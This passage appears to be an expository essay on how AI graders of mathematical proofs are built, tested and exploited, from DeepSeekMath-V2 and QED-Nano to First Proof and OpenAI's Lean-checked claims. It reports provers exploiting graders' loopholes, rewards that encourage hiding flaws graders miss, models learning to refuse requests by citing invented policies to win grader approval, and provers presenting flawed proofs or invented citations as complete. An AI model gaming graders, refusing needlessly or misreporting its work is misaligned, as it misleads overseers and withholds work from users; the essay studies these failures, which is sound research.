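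A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to whether a prover will exploit it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) planted fourteen kinds of empty answer in a small prover's training data so that it would sometimes produce them. They then trained the prover against seven graders that compared answers with a reference. On hard problems, the prover exploited a 97.9% accurate grader in all three runs, but a 93.3% accurate one in only one of three.

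In all 12 of the main runs with exploitation, the prover first exploited the empty answer with the highest product of two rates: how often the prover wrote it before training and how often the grader accepted it. The grader's false-pass rate alone predicted the first exploited answer in only six of those runs.

The exploitation occurred only on hard problems, and the training method helps explain why. With eight attempts per problem, an accepted attempt gets the weight

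√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

where q is the share of attempts that the grader accepts. If it accepts only one of the eight, that attempt gets a weight of about 2.5. If it accepts seven, each gets about 0.35. An empty answer to a hard problem is often the only one accepted, so training reinforces it strongly. Hard problems already make a larger share of a grader's passes wrong, and this method also gives each wrong pass more influence.

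Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation within 300 training steps when they didn't plant any empty answers. Their experiment is therefore better evidence of which weaknesses a prover will exploit than of how often exploitation happens by itself.

### How DeepSeek trained a grader of proofs

A grader that reads whole arguments is less likely to accept an empty answer, but it can still miss subtle flaws. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained such a grader and then used it to train a model that writes proofs.

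The grader's training data started with 17,503 problems from the Art of Problem Solving website. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematical experts scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. A proof that cited a published result could get full marks only if it also proved that result.

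The grader saw the problem, the proof and these general rules, but no reference solution. It had to describe any faults before giving a score. If its answer had the right format, its reward was

1 − |grader's score − expert's score|

A grader that gave 0.5 to a worthless proof would therefore earn half the reward.

This reward depends only on the score, so a grader could earn the full reward by correctly giving a flawed proof 0 while inventing the faults. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to check the criticisms. Experts first rated the grader's written analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. The meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings, and the researchers then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

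The average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier that produced these ratings had also supplied part of the grader's training reward, so some of the increase may come from the grader learning what the meta-verifier rates highly.

### A reward for admitting mistakes

DeepSeek's prover initially tended to call its proofs correct even when the grader easily found errors in them. Shao and colleagues therefore had it write a proof followed by an assessment of that proof, and they rewarded both:

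reward = 0.76 × grader's score + 0.24 × agreement × meta-verifier's rating

Agreement is 1 minus the difference between the prover's score for its own proof and the grader's score. The reward is 0 if the format is wrong. The table gives examples in which the meta-verifier fully approves of the self-assessment.

| Grader's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
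| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A prover that can't solve a problem earns more by reporting that its proof is flawed than by claiming that it is correct. But the reward measures honesty by agreement with the grader, so it penalizes the prover for reporting a flaw that the grader missed. Suppose the grader misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof a score of 1. The prover earns 0.76 if it reports the flaw and scores the proof 0, but 1 if it claims that the proof is perfect. The reward for self-assessment therefore encourages the prover to fix or report the flaws that the grader finds, and not to report those that the grader misses.

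### Labelling new proofs without humans

As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find, and the grader needed new training examples that included them. Expert labelling was slow, so Shao and colleagues automated it:

1. The grader analyses a new proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks it several times. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
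3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score given, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If none of the analyses finds a genuine fault, the proof gets a 1.
5. In the remaining cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

This procedure fully replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figures.

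The method can produce better labels than the grader's single verdicts. If one reading has a 5% chance of catching a flaw, the chance that at least one of 64 independent readings catches it is about 96%. The meta-verifier then has a specific claim to check, which is easier than searching the whole proof. The procedure assigns a low score only when several analyses are valid, but one valid analysis is enough to prevent a false label of 1. Training on these labels can teach the next grader to catch the flaw in one reading.

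If the chance of catching a flaw is practically zero, extra readings don't help. The flawed proof gets a score of 1, and the next grader learns to accept such proofs. The meta-verifier can't prevent this, because it only checks faults that the grader has reported.

### Who graded DeepSeek's results

In the most expensive tests, DeepSeekMath-V2 wrote 64 proofs of each problem and graded every one 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 gradings. Experts scored the highest-rated proofs:

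| Contest | Problems fully solved | Points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 on that Putnam, and the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues also report that the model's proofs passed all 64 gradings on the problems it fully solved, and that on the others it usually identified the real faults in its proofs. So on these 24 problems, the grading was still informative after training.

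These are strong results, but the experts worked with DeepSeek, and the paper doesn't say that they graded blind. They also scored DeepSeekMath-V2 on IMO-ProofBench, a larger set of olympiad problems, while Luong and colleagues' graders scored its competitors. Small differences between those scores could come from the difference in graders.

Other results in the paper have no human check. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 contest-style problems, but DeepSeek used its own final grader to decide which proofs were correct. DeepSeek had trained its prover, but not the other two models, to score well with this type of grader, so the comparison probably favours DeepSeekMath-V2.

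### QED-Nano and its marking schemes

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) applied a simpler method to a prover with 4 billion parameters, compared with 685 billion for DeepSeekMath-V2. They first trained it to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then used reinforcement learning on about 5,000 olympiad problems, for which Gemini 3 Pro had written marking schemes like those used by ProofGrader. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, scored 16 attempts at each problem from 0 to 7, and those scores were the reward.

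The researchers chose this grader by testing how well it ranked solutions to the same problem. A grader that gives every solution one point too many does no harm in this kind of training, because only differences from the group's average matter. They therefore subtracted each problem's average score before comparing graders. On 438 human-graded solutions from MathArena, GPT-OSS-20B was still off by 1.21 points on average. In a second test, with Gemini 3 Pro's scores as the standard, it did about as well as GPT-OSS-120B. Adding a reference solution made its grading slightly worse, so the final grader used only the marking scheme.

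Gemini 3 Pro also graded the final proofs. The last column of the table covers IMO-AnswerBench, whose problems have final answers that can be checked.

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After training with the grader | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| With extra computation per problem | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |

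Training with the grader raised the ProofBench score by 11.6 points but barely changed the IMO-ProofBench score. Part of the ProofBench gain could come from learning what ProofBench's type of marking scheme rewards, because the training schemes followed the same format and the grading prompts came from the same source. The 10-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench is better evidence of real improvement, since a persuasive argument can't make a wrong number match the answer key. The last row uses about 22 times as much text per problem. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) explains that QED-Nano writes several proofs, repeatedly merges them and then picks a winner itself.

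Qu and colleagues also had an experienced member of their team read a sample of the proofs. They found no clear evidence that QED-Nano had learned to exploit Gemini 3 Pro, although Gemini sometimes graded too leniently. In the worst case, it gave full marks to a long calculation for a 2025 IMO geometry problem. The human reader gave it 0 because it contained algebraic errors and skipped major steps.

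This is reassuring about the reported scores, but it is little evidence about the grader used in training. The person compared their own scores with Gemini's, whereas QED-Nano had learned from GPT-OSS-20B's. The human check was also incomplete, because for one long geometry proof the person gave 7 points and wrote that they would trust the model grader, given the proof's complexity.

### Wrong credit under weak and strong graders

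In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how a grader's mistakes accumulate during training with marking schemes. They trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria the grader had newly credited and counted a credit as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

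| Grader used in training | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The stronger grader greatly reduced the problem, and its errors didn't become more common as training went on. This suggests a good grader can remain useful for at least one training run.

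But a marking scheme can leave out something important. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, judges who used the marking schemes preferred the trained model's answers, while judges who didn't preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct. QED-Nano's human reader noticed a milder version of this problem in mathematics, where an answer could earn a point under one scheme for trivially restating the question.

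### Whether grader and prover can keep improving together

Shao and colleagues describe a cycle in which the grader improves the prover, the prover produces harder examples, and extra computation labels those examples to train a better grader. If this cycle can continue indefinitely, models can keep grading as provers get stronger, provided the grader gets more computation and another round of training.

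The opposing view is that each round inherits the blind spots of the previous one unless ground truth enters from outside. In DeepSeek's procedure, the prover starts each round as a copy of the new grader, and from the second round on, the grader starts from a model that combines proving and grading skills, so the two are likely to share misconceptions. On the Open Proof Corpus, o3 kept making the same mistakes when it reread a proof, and it was least accurate when grading its own proofs. If DeepSeek's grader behaves similarly, its 64 readings of a proof provide much weaker evidence than 64 independent readings would.

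DeepSeek's results support a limited version of the optimistic view. The cycle started from expert labels and worked for a few rounds, and expert-graded contest results remained excellent after two rounds without human labelling. This doesn't show that a tenth such round would help, or that the cycle would work on mathematics far from the original expert labels. The evidence for the pessimistic view is also limited, because the clearest failures involve weak graders, planted weaknesses or subjects other than mathematics. Still, grader and prover can improve together indefinitely only if flaws that no reading catches are rare and stay rare as the prover changes.

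### Evidence that would separate the two views

A rising score from the grader is consistent with both views. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. Software could compute exactly which reasons mattered, so the researchers could measure true quality while training with a faulty grader. An over-lenient grader's score reached 0.940, while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to list extra reasons, which that grader couldn't penalise. Training with the exact score instead raised true quality to an average of 0.871.

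A second model grader isn't an adequate substitute for this kind of check. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on general requests using small graders that had been taught to imitate GPT-OSS-120B. When the small graders gave scores without reasoning first, GPT-OSS-120B's scores eventually fell, which exposed the problem. When the small graders did reason first, GPT-OSS-120B's scores stayed high, but the trained models had learned to refuse requests, cite an invented policy and praise their own refusal. This trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training.

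For proofs, the most direct test would be to have outside experts grade a random sample of the proofs the grader passes after each training round, without seeing the grader's analyses. Each round should use new problems of equal difficulty, so that changes in difficulty don't hide changes in the grader. If the share of flawed proofs among the passes stays flat or falls over many rounds without new human labels, that supports the optimistic view. If the share rises along with the grader's scores, the prover is exploiting the grader. The sample must be fairly large to reveal rare flaws, because even if experts find none in 300 proofs, the true rate could be as high as about 1%.

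In a second experiment, researchers could start two identical training runs and give only one of them fresh expert labels each round. If experts judged the proofs from both runs equally good, the expert labels would be unnecessary, at least for that kind of mathematics. If the run without them produced worse proofs, the researchers could check whether its grader never caught the extra errors, even after many readings.

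## Graders on university and research mathematics

Olympiad problems draw on a small body of theorems that every judge knows. University mathematics uses many more, and how much a proof may leave out depends on the subject and the reader. In research, only a few specialists may be able to check a proof. Software can do a little of this checking. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), some open problems can be solved by finding an object that a program can test, but the vast majority require a proof of a general statement. Software can check that proof if it is formal, but otherwise a grader has to read it.

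### University proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 272 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. The problems came from textbooks and qualifying exams in ten subjects, and the researchers reworded them to keep models from recalling solutions. Five models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tried to prove each one.

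Forty-eight experts, all with at least some doctoral-level coursework, spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs in their own fields. Where possible, two experts read each proof and a third settled disagreements. The experts gave scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. A proof needed at least 0.9 to pass, which allows only minor gaps in the exposition, and 67.7% of the proofs passed.

Seven models then graded the same proofs using marking schemes that GPT-5.2 Pro had drafted and the experts had revised. The table shows three of these models. The last column and the bottom two graders' false fails are calculated from the published rates.

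| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% | 61% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the closest to the experts' 67.7%, partly because its mistakes cancel out. Out of every 100 proofs, it wrongly passed about 13 and wrongly failed about 8. GPT-5.2 Pro wrongly passed about 12 and wrongly failed about 6, so it was the better grader even though its pass rate was further from the experts'.

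A balanced accuracy of 77% would be near the bottom of the range that Naik and colleagues found on olympiad proofs, where the graders had no marking scheme. That doesn't necessarily mean university proofs are harder to grade. Many of the failed proofs, especially in analysis, scored 0.75 because they were structurally sound but had a subtle gap, such as confusing two kinds of convergence, and graders also had trouble with nearly correct proofs in competitions. In addition, all seven graders date from 2025 or earlier.

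Some of the graders' errors were related to the appearance of the proofs. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to give higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, though the correlations were weak (about 0.17 and 0.16). GPT-5.2 Pro did not. After adjusting for proof quality, Gonzalez and colleagues found that graders scored provers from their own model family almost no higher than other provers. On the 2025 USAMO, by contrast, o4-mini had a large bias towards OpenAI's provers.

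### Generous in combinatorics, harsh in complex analysis

The models' scores differed most from the experts' in combinatorics. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 4 Maverick's scores there were too high by 0.36 on average and Qwen 2.5 Max's by 0.30. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's scores were too low by 0.14 and Grok 4's by 0.15. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the models reward combinatorial arguments that merely look rigorous, and that in complex analysis they mark proofs down for leaving out routine steps, which human experts allow.

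Differences in proof quality could produce much of the same pattern. Combinatorics was one of the provers' weakest subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only 27.3% of the problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 only 9.1%, whereas the best provers' proofs in complex analysis were nearly all sound. A grader that gave every proof 0.8 without reading it would therefore look generous in combinatorics and harsh in complex analysis. Comparing how often each grader accepts flawed proofs in each subject would help separate the two explanations. The combinatorics pass rates are all multiples of 1/11, so they may be based on as few as 11 problems.

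Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether stricter instructions would help. One marking scheme accepted any sound argument by expert standards. The other penalised proofs that used advanced theorems without deriving them, as an undergraduate course might. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under the first scheme and 0.67 under the second. The researchers conclude that more detailed instructions would help little.

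That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. Every grader had a marking scheme, so the result doesn't contradict the large benefit Ma and colleagues found from adding one. The experts had graded by the first scheme, so a model that followed the second should have agreed with them less. The small change suggests that GPT-5.2 Pro barely enforced the ban on advanced theorems, unless few of the proofs broke it.

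### Known errors in published papers

A published paper is longer than an exam answer, and most of it is usually right. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 scientific papers with 91 known errors. The papers date from 2024 or later, and their authors acknowledged every error in a correction or retraction. Thirty-seven of the errors are in equations or proofs, and most of the others involve duplicated figures or inconsistent data.

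The graders read a whole paper, including its figures, and listed every error they could find. Any reported error that didn't match a known one counted as a false alarm.

| Grader | Recall | Precision | Found in at least one of four readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 21.1% | 6.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1% | 3.1% | 25.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 6.0% | 3.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.0% | 2.8% | 17.8% |
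| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

At o3's precision, a reader would have to check about 16 reported errors to find one known error. Each paper would have between three and four apparent false alarms. Some of these could be real errors that nobody had noticed, but when Son and colleagues asked experts to examine the models' reports on selected papers, the experts found only one such error, a wrong unit in a paper on materials.

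Extra readings helped o3 more here than on the Open Proof Corpus, where it mostly repeated its verdicts. Each reading of a long paper may cover different parts. On equations and proofs, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in at least one of four readings. The extra readings also produce more false alarms.

One of the mathematics papers had been withdrawn by its authors because of a gap in the central arguments for two theorems. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the gap and reported errors only in Section 3, the one part it didn't affect. o3 claimed that the paper misquoted a classical result, the Eichler–Shimura isomorphism, but the paper had used it correctly. A grader that only had to pass or fail the paper would have got credit for failing it, whatever its reasons.

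Later models do better. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26 of the mathematics and computer science papers, which contain 29 errors in equations or proofs. The model found over 50% of the errors without any special procedure. This result isn't directly comparable with o3's 21.1%, because o3 also had to find duplicated figures and other errors.

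A fairer comparison uses the 48 SPOT errors that a grader can find from the text alone. o3 found 34.6% of those in a single reading, so the improvement is probably closer to 15 points than to 30. Gemini's figure is based on only 29 errors, so chance could move it by nearly 20 points either way. The corrections and retractions were public well before Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared, so its training data may have included some of them.

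### Unpublished research questions

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by publishing ten questions from their own research, with answers that had never appeared in print or online. They kept the answers encrypted for a short time, and anyone could try the questions. Mathematicians discussed the resulting proofs in an online forum, but nobody graded them formally.

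Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini 3 Deep Think, in FirstProof. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved six of the ten problems, according to a majority of the experts who assessed its proofs. The experts disagreed on one of the six, Problem 8.

The organisers made the next round much stricter. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), they ran four systems themselves on ten new problems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others were programs that university teams had built to call public models many times. Thirty specialists then refereed the answers without knowing which system had written them. Two or three referees read each answer, and the editors combined their recommendations into one verdict.

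Referees judged each answer to be essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or deserving of rejection. Revisions to fix a mathematical error or gap counted as minor rather than major if the referee would trust a specialist to make them without anyone checking. Answers in the top two categories counted as passes.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of the run |
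|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 answers passed. ProofCouncil has only nine answers because of a technical fault, and faults also affected Momus's run. A pass meant that the mathematics was essentially correct, not that a journal would publish it. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 2 passed even though parts of it followed a published paper line by line without citing it, and a journal would probably have rejected it immediately for that.

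Reference solutions were less useful here than in competitions. ProofCouncil solved Problem 5, on a random differential equation, by a different route from the human solution and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. Problem 3 had no complete reference solution. The problem is to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality always holds, and its authors could prove the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed that result but proved the inequality for p = 1/k and, when k is at least 6, for p = 2/k. The referees considered this partly new and passed it. A marking scheme based on the authors' solution would probably have given it little credit.

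### How firm the verdicts were

Abouzaid and colleagues don't count how often referees changed their minds, but the editors' summaries give some idea of how much the referees disagreed. The editors describe no answer that one referee would have passed and another would have failed. The disagreements were smaller, such as whether one answer to Problem 8 needed major revisions or deserved rejection. In another case, a referee found a step unclear that turned out to follow from a textbook formula.

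This suggests that specialists can judge such proofs consistently when they have enough time. However, the referees weren't fully independent, because they worked at the same meeting and could ask each other mathematical questions, although the organisers told them to reach their own judgments. The split over Aletheia's answer in the first batch also shows that agreement isn't guaranteed.

The provers' confidence was much less reliable. The editors mention an open admission of incompleteness in five of the 22 failed answers and signs of one in a sixth. If the other 16 were all presented as complete, about half of the answers presented that way failed. For example, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro described its failed answer to Problem 5 as a complete and unconditional proof. Its instructions may have encouraged this, because they told it not to return until it had a complete proof.

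### How long checking takes

The referees met for two days in June 2026. If all 30 worked eight hours on both days, they spent about 12 hours on each answer, even though answers were limited to 12 pages. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answers cost about $12 each to produce, so checking them must have cost far more. On QEDBench, grading about 1,360 proofs took 1,000 hours, or roughly 45 minutes each, including second readings.

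Even obvious nonsense now takes longer to find. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI in an interview that he had counted 12 or 13 papers posted in two months about the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem. He said all but one were nonsense, and their style suggested to him that language models had written them. He used to dismiss such papers in about ten seconds but now needs a few minutes, because the worst one had a reasonable introduction and became nonsense only in the middle.

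*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) argues that even rare errors could make automated mathematics unusable. If a system writes 100 papers a day and one is flawed, a mathematician has to read all 100 to find out which. The argument also holds at much lower error rates, as long as nobody can tell the sound papers from the flawed ones without checking them.

This standard seems too strict, since mathematicians already build on a literature that contains errors, as SPOT's corrections and retractions show. A decent grader would help in the essay's example, where 1% of papers are flawed. If the grader caught 80% of the flawed papers and failed few sound ones, only about one in 500 of the papers it passed would be flawed. But the argument is stronger for current problems, where far more than 1% of proofs are flawed.

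### Aletheia's verdicts on its own answers

In an earlier case study, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used Aletheia on 700 conjectures listed as open in a public database of Paul Erdős's problems. The agent filtered its solutions using its own checks in ordinary prose, and human experts then judged the rest. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, Aletheia proposed solutions to 212 of the problems, and mathematicians could clearly judge 200 of them.

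| Expert verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct only on an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct as intended | 13 | 6.5% |

Experts rejected more than two-thirds of the answers that Aletheia had approved, and only 13, about one in fifteen, solved the problem that Erdős meant. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that five of the 13 seemed to be novel solutions, while for the other eight Aletheia had found solutions already in the literature.

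A checker could produce these figures without being especially bad. If Aletheia attempted all 700 problems and nearly every answer it held back was wrong, its checks passed about 22% of the wrong answers. That is not far above the 18% that Grayzel measured for GPT-OSS-120B on olympiad proofs with a reference solution. Most of Aletheia's approvals were wrong because correct answers to open problems are rare.

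Checks like these can't replace experts, but they can still save them a lot of work by leaving 212 answers to read instead of 700.

### Errors that competitions rarely test

In a competition, a prover gains little by citing the literature, because judges know the usual theorems and become suspicious of anything else. A research proof has to rely on other papers, so it can also fail by citing a result they don't contain. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 4 in First Proof's second batch quotes a theorem that is essentially the statement it had to prove. It credits the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of a paper by the problem's author, but the paper contains no such result. The rest of the proof follows trivially, so a grader that checked only whether each step followed from the last would pass it.

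Its answer to Problem 5 is more deceptive because the cited result exists. That result holds *almost everywhere*, meaning everywhere except on a negligible set, but the answer uses it as if it held everywhere. This skips the hardest part of the problem, and the editors say a non-expert would have trouble spotting the error.

Referees found wrong, irrelevant or invented citations in at least a dozen of the 39 answers, even though the university teams' systems tried to check their citations. To catch these errors, a grader has to open the source and compare every condition of the cited theorem with the way the proof uses it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, which built a test for graders from the referees' reports, let the graders search the web but blocked GitHub and the First Proof website, where they could have found the referees' verdicts.

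A proof can also be correct but prove the wrong statement. Moonshot's answer to Problem 4 proves a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. On QEDBench, provers assumed a graph was finite, which made an induction work, but the problem allowed infinite graphs. To catch such cases, *Pseudo-Formalization* adds a separate check in which the grader compares the theorem stated in the proof with the one in the problem.

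This check wouldn't catch most of Aletheia's 50 unintended solutions if they matched the literal wording of the problems. An olympiad committee tries to remove loopholes before the contest, but a conjecture in a database may leave out a condition that specialists take for granted. The grader then needs to know what the person who posed the problem meant, which may not be written down with the problem.

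Unstated conventions can also make a grader reject a sound proof. Problem 7 of First Proof's first batch concerns semisimple Lie groups, a class of continuous symmetry groups. Specialists assume that these groups are linear, although not all of them are. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that this unstated assumption can lead a grader to find a flaw that isn't there. One of Aletheia's two proofs of the problem contained a different, well-hidden error that was fatal. To test whether their grader could find it, the researchers had to add the missing convention and cut the second half of the proof.

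The hardest errors to grade may be gaps that a proof covers with a phrase such as "by standard arguments". Abouzaid and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which the answers work through routine steps in great detail and then pass quickly over the hardest one. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 8 is mostly clear, but at the crucial step it gives one vague paragraph and cites several important works that don't support the claim.

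Competition graders can fail any proof that calls a non-obvious step trivial. In research, that rule would also reject sound proofs. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 9 calls some results standard although they come from recent papers, and it doesn't cite those papers where it uses the results. But the results are real, the papers are in its bibliography, and the answer passed. An unsound proof can use much the same wording, so a grader can tell the two apart only by finding the result in the literature or proving it.

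## OpenAI's mathematical releases of autumn 2026

For First Proof's second batch, thirty specialists spent two days refereeing 39 short answers. That autumn, OpenAI released mathematical results from non-public models far faster than any such panel could read them. *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (Rai, 2026) reports that one of these models began training on 28 August. Less than a month later, OpenAI credited it with solving more than 100 long-standing problems.

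| Date | Claim | Checks by the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | A smooth fluid flow can break down (Navier–Stokes) | A Lean proof, which doesn't match the written paper |
| 6 October | 722 manuscripts on 372 problems | Lean proofs of about 42% of the main results; mathematicians have read some of the manuscripts |
| 26 October | The Kakeya conjecture holds in every dimension, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | Experts have had the model's output since the announcement |
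| 26 October | Quantum Yang–Mills theory exists | A Lean proof, whose match with the problem five physicists have checked |

The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction, and mathematicians had proved it only up to three dimensions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis puts a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain logic problem, and researchers had long assumed it was true. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI released the model's output on both so that experts could start working out what the results mean. The October collection had already included the four-dimensional case of Kakeya, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

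### What a formal proof guarantees

A model grader gives an opinion on an argument, whereas Lean checks a proof mechanically. Someone writes the definitions, theorem and proof in Lean's programming language, and a small program called the kernel verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

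Lean's kernel applies fixed rules, so false alarms don't pile up in long proofs as they do with a model grader, and polished writing can't affect the result. The kernel could have a bug, but it is small enough for people to inspect, and separate programs can recheck its work. An author could also add an unproved assumption or leave a placeholder for a missing step, but Lean can list both.

Lean doesn't check whether a theorem means what its author intended. For example, Lean's ordinary subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, ...) gives 3 − 5 = 0, because the result must also be a natural number. A careless subtraction can therefore turn a hard theorem into an easy one. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because if no object satisfies a theorem's conditions, every claim about such objects is true, and Lean will accept a proof of any of them.

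So somebody still has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, but not the proof. This usually saves a lot of work, because the statement is much shorter than the proof. But a formal proof also doesn't guarantee that an article published alongside it is correct, and OpenAI's first big result shows why this matters.

### The Navier–Stokes proof and its paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as water and air. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that it can, and comes with a Lean proof. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the model's solution as a vortex that spirals in towards a point and speeds up until its velocity becomes infinite in a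 finite time.

The institute would accept a proof of any one of four statements. OpenAI claims to have proved two of them, labelled C and D, which allow an external force to act on the fluid as long as the force is smooth. Without that condition, the problem would be easy, because anyone could pick a flow that breaks down, put it into the equations and call whatever is left over the force. A Lean theorem that left out the condition would pass the kernel's check but prove almost nothing, so a human reader has to confirm that it is there.

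In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account that its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and that GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours on the Lean version. On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge published a study showing that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

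If Hansen is right, Lean has verified the theorem but not the argument in the paper. A grader could then be right that the paper has a fatal gap, even though the theorem is true. Readers who want to know why the flow breaks down would have to rely on the paper's unchecked argument, because it is the readable one. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, told a meeting at the Royal Society that the labs were doing only one part of the job.

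The Clay Mathematics Institute described the problem as "apparently" solved and said that the proof still needed examination, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. The institute's rules make that examination deliberately slow.

### The Kepler conjecture

The best-known proof that referees couldn't finish checking was also very long. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which dates from 1611 and holds that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. His proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with a huge amount of computer calculation. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who worked on it for years. They reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't certify the whole proof because they had no way to check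 all of the calculations.

Hales wasn't satisfied with 99%. He started a project to formalise the proof, using systems older than Lean, and finished it with about twenty collaborators in 2014, after some eleven years.

Hales's project took far longer than OpenAI's 17 hours, but the slower method had an advantage. Hales understood his own argument and rewrote it so that his collaborators could formalise it piece by piece, which meant that the people translating the proof knew what it was supposed to say. For Navier–Stokes, models wrote both versions, and nobody noticed that they differed until an outside team checked.

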